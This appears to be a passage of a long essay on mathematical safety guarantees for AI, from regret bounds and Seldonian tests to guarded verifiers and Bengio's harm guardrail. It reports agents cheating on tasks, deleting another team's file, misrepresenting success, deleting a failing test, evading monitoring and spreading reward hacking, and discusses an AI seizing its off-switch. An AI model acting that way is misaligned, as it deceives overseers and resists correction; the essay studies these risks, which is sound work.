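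A capable agent needs far more than two hypotheses, so it matters how C depends on the size of the hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, separate two costs: how much the agent has to find out, and how much it loses while finding it out. For the first, they give a method of estimation whose total squared error over T steps is at most

β = ln(2|H|/δ)

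with probability at least 1 − δ, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

The proof sets up a prediction market in which each hypothesis is a gambler and the odds are the agent's predictions. The true hypothesis reliably profits when the odds are wrong, and the odds are set so that the gamblers' total wealth never changes. Each hypothesis starts with a share 1/(2|H|) of that wealth, so the true one can grow its wealth by a factor of at most 2|H|. Because winnings compound, the cap on total error grows only logarithmically with |H|. With δ = 0.05, β is about 6 for ten hypotheses and about 24 for a billion.

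The second cost is the decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε). Roughly, it is the most an agent can lose per step if the truth is within ε of its current estimate, too close for its own actions to show the difference. The regret bound is

Reg(T) ≤ 2T · dec(√(β/T)) + terms of about order √T.

If dec(ε) is at most cε, the main term is 2c√(βT). Going from ten hypotheses to a billion then only doubles this term, provided c stays the same. However, c can be enormous even when there is little to learn.

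### The password game

Kosoy found a simple game in which no agent can achieve a regret bound that one might hope for in environments without traps. Let K be the length of the shortest description of the environment, and let D be its diameter, the number of steps a good policy needs to get between the two states that are furthest apart. Under this bound, regret would grow as some power of K and of D, and more slowly than T. The hope is reasonable because K measures how much there is to learn, and Russo and Van Roy had shown that in bandit problems regret grows as the square root of the information to be learned.

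1. The environment has a secret password of k bits. The agent types one bit at a time, and the state is the string it has typed so far.
2. If the k bits match the password, the agent enters a winning state, where it earns 1 per step for as long as it stays.
3. If they do not match, the terminal clears and the agent starts again from the empty string.
4. Every other state earns 0.

There are no traps, because the agent can always start again. The diameter is less than 2k. The description is also short, since the rules take a few lines and the password takes k bits. But each failed attempt rules out only one password, so if all passwords are equally likely, even the best strategy needs about half of 2^k attempts on average.

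At a million keystrokes per second, a 40-bit password takes about eight and a half months to find on average. A 60-bit password takes about 1.1 million years, though K is only 20 bits larger and D only 40 steps larger.

This contradicts the bound. The agent can make at most 2^k/k attempts in its first 2^k steps, so it finds the password with probability at most 1/k, and its regret is close to 2^k. The bound allows regret of only a power of k times 2^(ck), for some c below 1, which is far smaller for large k.

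So a theorem cannot guarantee fast learning by assuming only that an environment is simple to describe and forgiving of mistakes. Its bound must include a factor that grows exponentially with K, or its hypothesis class must exclude password-like environments. Kosoy blames the usual definition of the guarantee rather than the agent. That definition compares the agent with a policy that knows the password from the start, and not knowing a password is hardly a failure of intelligence. Kosoy's programme therefore looks for hypothesis classes with the kind of structure the real world has, such as separate parts or processes that run at different speeds.

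As in the game, the time an AI needs to learn human values would depend on the kind of feedback people can give, so it could not be predicted from the length of a description of those values alone. If people answer well-chosen questions one at a time, 60 answers could settle 60 bits. If they can only say whether the whole result is right, learning the same 60 bits could take a million years.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

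All these bounds assume realizability, which is unlikely to hold in practice. An exact model of the world would be too large for the agent to use. The world also contains other agents, and if Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) that when realizability fails, a Bayesian agent can become confidently wrong, with no limit on its regret.

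Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every odd-numbered bit is 0. That hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the odd bits are always 0, whatever they imply about the even bits. It can be exactly true even if the even bits follow a pattern that no computer could reproduce.

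The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. If M(a) is the set of distributions over outcomes that hypothesis M allows after action a, the value of a is

f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[reward],

and the agent picks the action with the highest f(a). Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations in which there is no good basis for a single probability.

Kosoy illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn than on the first, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, because the second urn's two bets would be worth $100 in total, so they couldn't both be worth less than $50. But if the probability of red may be anything from 40% to 60%, each bet is worth $40 in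 the worst case.

The same thesis describes a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis can specify the average number of trips without specifying how they divide between the two destinations. Ordinary bandit theory does not apply because the traffic has no fixed distribution, and adversarial bandit theory does not apply because a small change to the lights might abruptly change where people drive. Kosoy's algorithm still has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

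The drawback is a weaker benchmark. Kosoy compares the agent with the best reward it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis, not with the best it could have earned. Suppose the old procedure has a harm rate of 2%, and the agent's only true hypothesis about the new one is that its rate stays between 0.5% and 3%. The old procedure gives the best guarantee, so an agent that always uses it has no regret. That agent causes 20 harms per thousand requests, even if the new procedure would have caused five. A richer class of hypotheses helps. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the class also contains "the new procedure's rate never exceeds 1%", and this is true, an agent with low regret causes at most about 10 harms per thousand requests.

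The realizability assumption is still needed, but it is much weaker, since the class only has to contain some true partial description of the world. The set of all distributions is always such a description, but it guarantees nothing. The theorem is useful only if the class contains a true description strong enough that even the worst case it allows is good.

The results have become more general since 2024. Appel and Kosoy used the decision-estimation coefficient to characterise which problems of this kind an agent can learn with regret below T raised to some power less than 1. They also extended the theory from single choices to episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, where an opponent can choose each next state from a permitted set. Regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) in the best earlier result. For pure prediction, *Ambiguous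 Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lets a learner name several possible answers, and proves that the smallest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is always either constant, of order √N, or of order N, up to logarithmic factors.

These rates are still slow. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the expression H√(S³AT) comes to about 447,000 after a million episodes, out of a maximum possible loss of about a million. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes two billion episodes to bring the bound on average loss down to 1%. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient. The environment resets after every episode, so no mistake has lasting effects. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, and it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents, but only in problems with no states and a finite number of outcomes.

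### From low regret to alignment

If theorists had a good bound for a rich enough class, designers would only have to choose an objective on which any near-optimal score means safe behaviour, and prove that their algorithm has low regret on it. This could also cover corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it and switch it off. If seizing control of the off-switch would ruin the score, an algorithm with the proven bound won't do it, and designers don't have to mention off-switches in the proof.

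If seizing the switch adds at least L to regret, and expected regret is at most B, the probability that the AI seizes it is at most B/L. With B = 1,665 over a million steps, the probability of an early seizure that forfeits half of all possible reward is at most about 0.3%.

The right objective need not be a full account of human values. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2021) describes Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse, in the user's judgment, than if the user had worked alone. The AI learns to predict what the user would do in the next hour and how she would later judge the results. It might then draw five plans at random from those she could have chosen, and carry out the best. If her own plans lead to disaster at most 1% of the time, the best of five does so at most 5% of the time, and the AI takes over only when the expected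 benefit outweighs the added risk. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that such a system would be safe if its predictions were accurate, or even if they had a provably small error.

Byrnes doubts that anyone can get the proof without first solving the problems it is supposed to bypass. He finds it very hard to make any algorithm that could plausibly reach human-level intelligence provably corrigible, so an argument that establishes corrigibility without that work seems "too easy" to him. In a reply printed in Byrnes's post, Kosoy compares the argument to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack within the model, including those nobody has thought of, and producing it takes hard work and some unproven assumptions.

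The comparison with cryptography answers the objection that the argument is suspicious because it doesn't list the dangers. It does less to show that the assumptions will be as good as cryptography's, which people have spent decades trying to break. Kosoy accepts that a secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password, and that designers would have to check that the assumptions hold in the actual system. One assumption is that the AI affects the world only through its intended output, so the theorem wouldn't cover an AI that exploited a bug in its operating system.

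Byrnes's more specific objection concerns how an AI learns a new subject. He thinks it has to steer its own thinking by choosing which ideas to pursue, setting itself subgoals and noticing which lines of thought are productive. Such a system pursues goals while it learns, and these may not match the objective its designers chose, which researchers call inner misalignment. He expects that, by default, it will discover that controlling its off-switch would help it keep learning. Any proof of a regret bound would then have to address this danger explicitly.

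Kosoy agrees that the AI must steer its own thinking, and is trying to formalise agents that do. In this framework, inner misalignment takes the form of malign hypotheses in the prior, which might predict well until a false prediction would do harm. Kosoy says the programme specifies a standard for algorithms to meet, not a type of algorithm. Byrnes answered that a proof of a regret bound for a human-level learner would include a lemma that the learner's goals are aligned, and that anyone who had proved the lemma would no longer need the bound. Kosoy could not see what the lemma would be if not another performance guarantee.

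Byrnes and Kosoy also disagree about whether such bounds exist. Byrnes thinks that algorithms capable enough to invent concepts may have no provable regret bound at all. Kosoy takes human brains and deep learning as evidence that the bounds exist. Kosoy argues that no algorithm can learn everything, so these systems must be suited to some class of environments, and their generality suggests that this class has a simple description. Theorists would then have to find the class and prove the bounds. Byrnes pointed out that nobody has such a guarantee for the brain or the Go program AlphaGo. Kosoy replied that research is about getting things one does not yet have.

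Brains show that powerful general learners are possible, but Kosoy's inference requires low regret on an objective that somebody else has chosen. Humans, our best example of a general learner, have drifted away from the objective that shaped them. Byrnes notes that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraceptives.

After the exchange, the inference from a regret bound to corrigibility remains valid, but it depends on a premise that Byrnes disputes. He said he found no flaw in the inference itself. If he is right about the premise, proving the bound includes most of the work of alignment, though the bound would still be useful as a precise statement of what that work must achieve.

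The size of the bound also matters. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an AI that seized its off-switch in the last thousand of a million steps could lose at most 1,000 in reward over those steps. A regret bound of 1,665 would not rule that out, however badly people fared afterwards.

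## The case for bounds at a stated sample size

A company about to release an AI agent wants to know how likely the agent is to cause harm, given the tests already run. A finite-sample bound addresses this question directly. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, and if there are too few observations, the bound is visibly weak. A limit theorem doesn't answer the question, and a regret bound describes a learning process more than a finished system.

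The best-known form is the PAC guarantee, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. If a learner picks one of m candidate systems, Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all the candidates together, shows that n = 2 ln(2m/δ)/ε² observations are enough to come within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 212,000 observations for a thousand candidates and 350,000 for a million. It is attractive that the required sample grows so slowly with the number of candidates, but a neural network has so many possible settings that such bounds are usually vacuous.

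### Probably approximately aligned policies

Most tests of alignment count a system as aligned until someone catches it misbehaving. Berdoz and Wattenhofer, in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, consider this too weak for an agent that sets taxes or public spending, where one bad decision could outweigh all the benefits. They want a guarantee before the agent acts and adapt the PAC form to get one.

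In their model, each citizen assigns a utility to every possible state of society, and a welfare function combines these utilities, for instance by averaging them. Let W^π(s) be the discounted welfare that policy π can expect from state s onwards. The policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, for any given state s,

W^π(s) ≥ (the most any policy could expect from s) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ.

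The agent plans with a world model, which estimates how likely each action is to lead to each new state. For every available action, it draws possible next states from the model and asks a random sample of citizens to rate them. It then repeats the process from those states to a depth of H steps, and takes the action with the highest estimated total. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that this works if the world model is accurate enough. For every state and action, its error, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, must be below

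ε²(1 − γ)⁴/(8ΔW²),

where γ is the discount factor and ΔW is the gap between the highest and lowest possible discounted welfare.

This condition is severe. If γ = 0.9 and ε is 1% of ΔW, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, so for an event with a true probability of 50%, the model's estimate has to be within 0.0025 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, confirming that accuracy from observations would take about three billion trials of a single action in a single state.

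The planning is also infeasible. Even with a perfect world model and a tolerance of 10%, the theorem requires the agent to look at least 64 steps ahead, and running the algorithm directly would require going through more than 10⁵⁰⁰ imagined states. Berdoz and Wattenhofer set out to make the number of samples independent of the number of possible states, and they succeed, but they do not aim for efficiency. They also recognise that the accuracy condition is hard to meet, and propose a weaker standard under which a safeguard blocks any action that might lead to a state from which even the best policy would be unsatisfactory.

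The probability δ covers only bad luck in drawing citizens and imagined states. It excludes the chance that the world model is wrong, because the theorem takes the model's accuracy as given. The theorem also assumes that people's interests never change. It therefore specifies what a government would need to know before trusting such an agent, but provides no way to check whether the government has that knowledge.

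### The cost of reaching agreement

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's agent asks people what they want, and people answer with a rating. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach agreement when they start from different beliefs. There are M tasks, each with at most D states and its own objective function, which scores every state between 0 and 1. Each of the N agents, some human and some artificial, has its own prior over each task's states. The agents exchange messages until, on every task, their expected scores differ by at most ε, with an overall failure probability of at most δ.

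Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one person, one AI and one task, the bound reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible task states. With ε = δ = 0.05, the second term is 160,000. D is usually much larger, since a task that takes 40 yes-or-no facts to describe has about 1.1 trillion states. Scott Aaronson showed earlier that two agents who share a prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages, or 8,000 here, however many states there are. So the dependence on D comes from starting with different priors, which is the realistic case for a person and a machine.

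The bound grows quickly with the number of tasks and agents. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the first term and multiplies the second by 8, while doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128.

The agents in this theorem are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, send messages without noise and know at the start how each other's information is structured. When Nayebi gives the agents limited computing power and noisy messages instead, the resources they need grow exponentially in the number of states, tasks and agents. Nayebi regards the idealised version as a best case, so anything inefficient there is worth avoiding in practice. Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which show that no protocol is efficient when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. The conclusion depends on these lower bounds, because an upper bound alone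 leaves open the possibility that a cleverer protocol might do better.

A person and an AI could exchange enough messages to meet the criterion and still settle on the same mistaken estimate, because the criterion requires only that they agree.

### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the rest

Both theorems set a high standard, either near-optimal decisions in any state or agreement on every objective. A developer can get a usable number by requiring only that one measurable kind of harm stay below a stated limit. Philip Thomas and colleagues built a family of algorithms around this idea in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). They called the algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a definition of harm, a limit and a probability δ, and the algorithm works as follows.

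1. It splits the data at random into two parts.
2. On one part, it searches for the candidate that performs best among those it expects to pass the safety test.
3. On the other part, it computes an upper bound on the candidate's harm that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. If not, it returns "no solution found".

The split matters because a candidate looks better on the data used to select it. Suppose a developer tests a thousand versions of the new procedure for customer requests on the same 50 requests, and every version has a true harm rate of 5%. About 77 of them will cause no harm on those requests, and the developer will pick one of these. Testing the chosen version on fresh data removes this bias, whether it is a simple formula or a neural network that nobody can interpret.

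Now suppose the developer can run any version on 2,000 past requests in a sandbox, uses half of them to choose a version and half to test it, and wants to be 95% sure that the harm rate is at most 3%. Hoeffding's inequality is too loose here. With 1,000 test requests its margin is 3.9 percentage points, so even a version that did no harm would fail. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes lets a version pass if it causes at most 20 harms. A version with a true rate of 1% then passes almost every time, but one with a rate of 2%, which is also acceptable, passes only about 56% of the time. A version just above the 3% limit passes about 3% of the time.

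The algorithm therefore errs mostly on the safe side, and when it finds no solution, the company can keep the old procedure. Thomas and colleagues showed that the method can still be useful. They applied it to tasks including predicting students' grades without favouring one sex and adjusting insulin doses for simulated diabetic patients.

The guarantee covers one run of the procedure. A developer who gets "no solution found" will be tempted to adjust the system and try again. If 20 unsafe candidates each take a fresh test that they have up to a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 64%. Reusing the old test data is worse, because the developer also starts to select candidates that happen to do well on that data.

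In 2025 Chittepu, Metevier, Thomas and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They optimise the language model for helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then test the result on held-out data. They prove that the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most δ. They tried the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The limit applies to the average score from the learned model of harm, so a harmful response that this model scores as harmless also counts as harmless in the guarantee.

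### What conformal prediction promises

A Seldonian test accepts or rejects a whole system. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, attaches a guarantee to a system's individual outputs. The system gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

Suppose an agent scores how odd each possible action looks for a given request, and experts have marked the right action for 99 past requests. To get 90% coverage, the designer sorts the 99 scores of the right actions and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold. For a new request, the agent returns the set of all actions with scores at or below the threshold. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first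 90 with probability at least 90%. This holds even if the scores are bad, but bad scores make the sets larger.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model proposes several next steps, and a threshold removes the implausible ones. If more than one is left, the robot asks a person for help. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the method to written answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their procedure breaks an answer into separate claims and drops the least certain ones until, with the chosen probability, everything left is correct. An answer with no claims left also counts as correct.

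The coverage is an average over requests, so it can be high even when the procedure fails on the most important ones. Suppose 95% of requests are routine and 5% are large payments. A procedure whose set contains the right action for every routine request and for none of the large payments still has the promised 95% coverage. Users would probably not notice the problem until a large payment went wrong.

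The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples and a target of 90% coverage, about 6% of calibration sets give true coverage below 85%, and the designer can't tell whether theirs is one of them. That is awkward for anyone who chose finite-sample bounds to get a guarantee about a particular system. The designer can fix this by using a stricter threshold, which gives a coverage guarantee that holds with high probability over the calibration data.

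Averaging over requests is harder to fix. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues have proved that, when cases vary continuously and designers assume nothing further, no method can promise coverage for each individual case and still give usefully small sets. Designers can calibrate separately for groups they name in advance, such as large payments, but each group needs its own data. A useful set with 95% coverage requires at least 19 examples from the group, and one with 99.9% coverage requires at least 999. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds quantities such as the average loss over the worst few per cent of responses. This guarantee accounts for severe failures, provided the calibration data contain enough of them.

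### The price of rare failures

The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. If a system fails with probability p, independently on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand such trials give a bound of 0.3%, while a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a bound of one in a billion would then take about 4.7 billion trials.

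Engineers do use one in a billion as a standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considers aircraft software, where a catastrophic failure should have a probability of around one in a billion per hour. Three billion hours of testing without a failure would take about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli also examined the usual alternatives and found that models that extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs need far too much testing as well.

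The other way to avoid this problem was redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in ten billion runs. Testers can verify each program's failure rate with 300,000 runs without a failure. But they can't verify independence without observing joint failures, which brings back the original problem. Experiments had also already found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

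A developer who uses one AI model to monitor another relies on the same assumption. Suppose the agent misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks and the monitor misses one problem in 100,000 on average. If the monitor misses one in 100 of the problems this agent causes, the combined failure rate is one in ten million, a thousand times the rate expected under independence. Testing the pair together would reveal this, but only after tens of millions of tasks.

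AI developers can often test faster than aircraft engineers can, because many tests of an agent take minutes and thousands can run at once. The three million failure-free trials needed to support a failure rate of one in a million may therefore be feasible. Whether that rate is good enough depends on the scale of use and the harm per failure. At this rate, an agent that handles a billion requests a year would fail about a thousand times.

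### An interval for a current measurement

Current tests of AI agents are much smaller than this. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

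According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios span 11 environments and each variant runs five times. If every scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% are not, so there were probably more runs. But runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, whatever the actual number of runs.

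Astra's score of 0.8% on 140 independent runs corresponds to about one cheat, and the exact 95% interval for one cheat in 140 runs goes from 0.02% to 3.9%. The calculation is rough, since the effective number of runs may differ between models, but Astra could plausibly cheat anywhere from once in 5,000 runs to once in 26. Its interval overlaps with that of Claude Opus 5.5, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two cheats less. Both clearly cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Faisal reports at 62.8%. A test of this size can find large differences between agents, but it is much too small to show that any agent is reliable.

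More runs of the same scenarios would show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them, but would show nothing about scenarios outside the test. A score of 0.8%, for example, could mean that Astra cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the tasks an agent will meet, and the agent never cheated in any of them, it might still cheat in up to 11% of the kinds of task it meets in use. Only more scenarios can reduce that figure. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which serves the same purpose as the held-out data in a Seldonian algorithm.

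All this assumes that the testers recognise cheating when it happens. UK AISI uses a language model to review what agents did in its own evaluations, and it treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. If a reviewer catches 80% of cheats at random, a thousand apparently clean runs bound the true rate at 0.375% instead of 0.3%. But if it always misses a particular kind of cheat, no number of runs gives a bound on that kind. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers one remedy, which is to plant exploits in the tasks and have a program detect when an agent uses them. This makes the count reliable for the planted exploits, though not for those the agent invents.

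### When the deployed cases differ from the tested ones

Each of these bounds on a tested system assumes that the cases it meets in use come from the same source as the cases in the test. A tester can sometimes allow for a difference. If no case is more than w times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. With w = 10, a thousand trials without a failure support a bound of 3% instead of 0.3%. But if some case occurs in use and never in the test, w is infinite and there is no bound.

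AI agents can behave very differently in testing and deployment even when the task stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company could compute a correct bound from any number of tests on lone agents, but that bound would not apply to the same agents deployed in teams.

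A change of wording can have a similar effect. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program after being told that the test measures "your ability". The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. Hoang then defined the model's own ability in the prompt as its own reasoning, and the model used the engine in none of five attempts. With 95% confidence, the first result implies a rate of at least 86%, and the second implies a rate of at most 45%. Both bounds can be right because each applies to the model with a particular prompt. Hoang also doubts that the original behaviour was cheating, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. If so, the tester has to define failure before trials can measure how often it happens.

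The most direct way to avoid the mismatch is to sample from actual use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it failed to convert. If the sessions were independent, each rate is accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points for these users and these agents. This precision came from observing about 170 severe cases of each behaviour, all of which had already happened in real projects. A company can accept that many cases when the harm is a deleted test, which someone can restore, but not when nobody can repair the harm.

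## The case for putting safety before performance

Good performance elsewhere does not make up for irreparable harm. A regret bound combines gains and losses into a single number, and a developer can prove that this number is small without showing that any particular disaster is unlikely. Some theorists therefore want the main theorem to bound harm, and would accept a separate, possibly weaker result about the system's usefulness.

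### Rewards and costs

The standard way to keep the two apart is the constrained MDP, which adds a cost for each state and action and a limit d on the total. The agent has to find the policy π that

maximises E_π[total reward] subject to E_π[total cost] ≤ d.

Suppose a fast procedure for customer requests earns 1 per request and does harm 5% of the time, while a slow one earns 0.6 and does harm 1% of the time. If the average harm rate must not exceed 2%, the best policy uses the fast procedure for a random quarter of requests and earns 0.7 per request.

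A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each harm. The agent would then always use the fast procedure if the penalty were below 10 and always use the slow one if it were above 10. The designer would have to know the rates to choose the penalty, whereas a limit of 2% means the same thing whatever the rates are.

Whether an agent meets the limit can depend on when the limit has to hold. Suppose the limit is 3%, and a learning agent uses a policy with a harm rate of 10% for its first 200 requests and one with a rate of 1% for the next 800. It causes 28 expected harms in 1,000 requests, so it meets the limit on average, and its final policy is well within the limit. But its average so far is above the limit from the first request until the 900th.

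| When the limit must hold | What the agent may do while learning | What the designer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| On average over training | Exceed the limit early and make up for it later | Some policy within the limit, and mistakes that leave later options intact, for instance because the environment resets |
| At the end of training | Anything | A simulator or sandbox that resembles real use and in which harm does not count |
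| At every step | Only what it can already show to be within the limit | A known safe policy, or known constraints and a good model of what each action does |

A limit that holds at every step requires the most prior knowledge, because the agent has no data at the first step and its safety depends entirely on what the designer already knows. The company in Wu and colleagues' paper knows what its default option earns. An engineer who knows how a robot arm's motors respond can block a dangerous command before the arm moves. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a very capable agent acting in the open world, and the alignment proposals differ mainly in where that knowledge would come from.

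### World model, specification and verifier

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components to bring about a similar change for AI. One of its examples is a machine that makes DNA to order.

1. A *world model* describes what the AI's outputs would cause. Here it relates the molecular structure of a DNA sequence to disease.
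2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. Here the risk that someone could use the sequence to make a pathogen or a poison must stay below a stated bound.
3. A *verifier* checks whether the output meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure that other people can check. The machine makes the sequence only if it passes.

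The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs reach the world only through the verifier. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a few hundred lines of code written by people can check the proof. The world model may also be easier to understand than the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing well.

Unlike an ordinary reward, a specification must be something an agent can satisfy completely. Once the agent has satisfied it, optimizing further gains nothing, so the agent has less reason to look for gaps in the wording.

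Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. A verifier that would cover every possible input if it ran forever reaches only level 6, which is too low to count as a strong guarantee. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer knows how much the verifier has covered so far. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure.

The proof is about the world model, which may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 90%, so even a flawless proof leaves up to a 10% chance of failure. People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should specify a set of things each person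 might do, much like Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses, and that the proof should cover all of them. This makes the model easier to get right, but it also makes the verifier reject more agents.

Some critics object that the world is too complex to model. Proponents reply that an AI could threaten humanity only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, which would require an accurate model, so if the danger is real, good models must be possible. But a model good enough to carry out one harmful plan may be far from good enough to rule out all of them.

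### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple directed the programme at first. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

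Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for modelling and proof because general frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Ammann, reports that the programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It runs until the end of 2027.

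That field has a good precedent. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections that power grids and water systems depend on. Such a firewall would be valuable, but its success would be only limited evidence that a gatekeeper could make a powerful general agent safe, because the firewall's specification is much easier to write than "do no harm".

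### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

Without a world model that everyone trusts, a designer could use many models at once. In his talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Yoshua Bengio describes a robot in front of two doors. Under one model, going left kills people and going right gets the robot cake. Under the other, going left gets it cake and going right does nothing. If both models fit everything the robot has seen, it should go right, since neither predicts harm there.

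*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. Imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data, and one unknown member is right. That member may be outvoted, but if the committee always adopts the highest estimate of harm, its estimate is never too low. However, someone can always invent a theory that predicts disaster, so the rule has to take plausibility into account.

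1. The guardrail starts with a prior over a list of theories and updates it as data come in.
2. It ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It calculates the probability of harm from a proposed action under each theory it has kept, and takes the highest.
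4. If this figure exceeds a chosen limit, it blocks the action.

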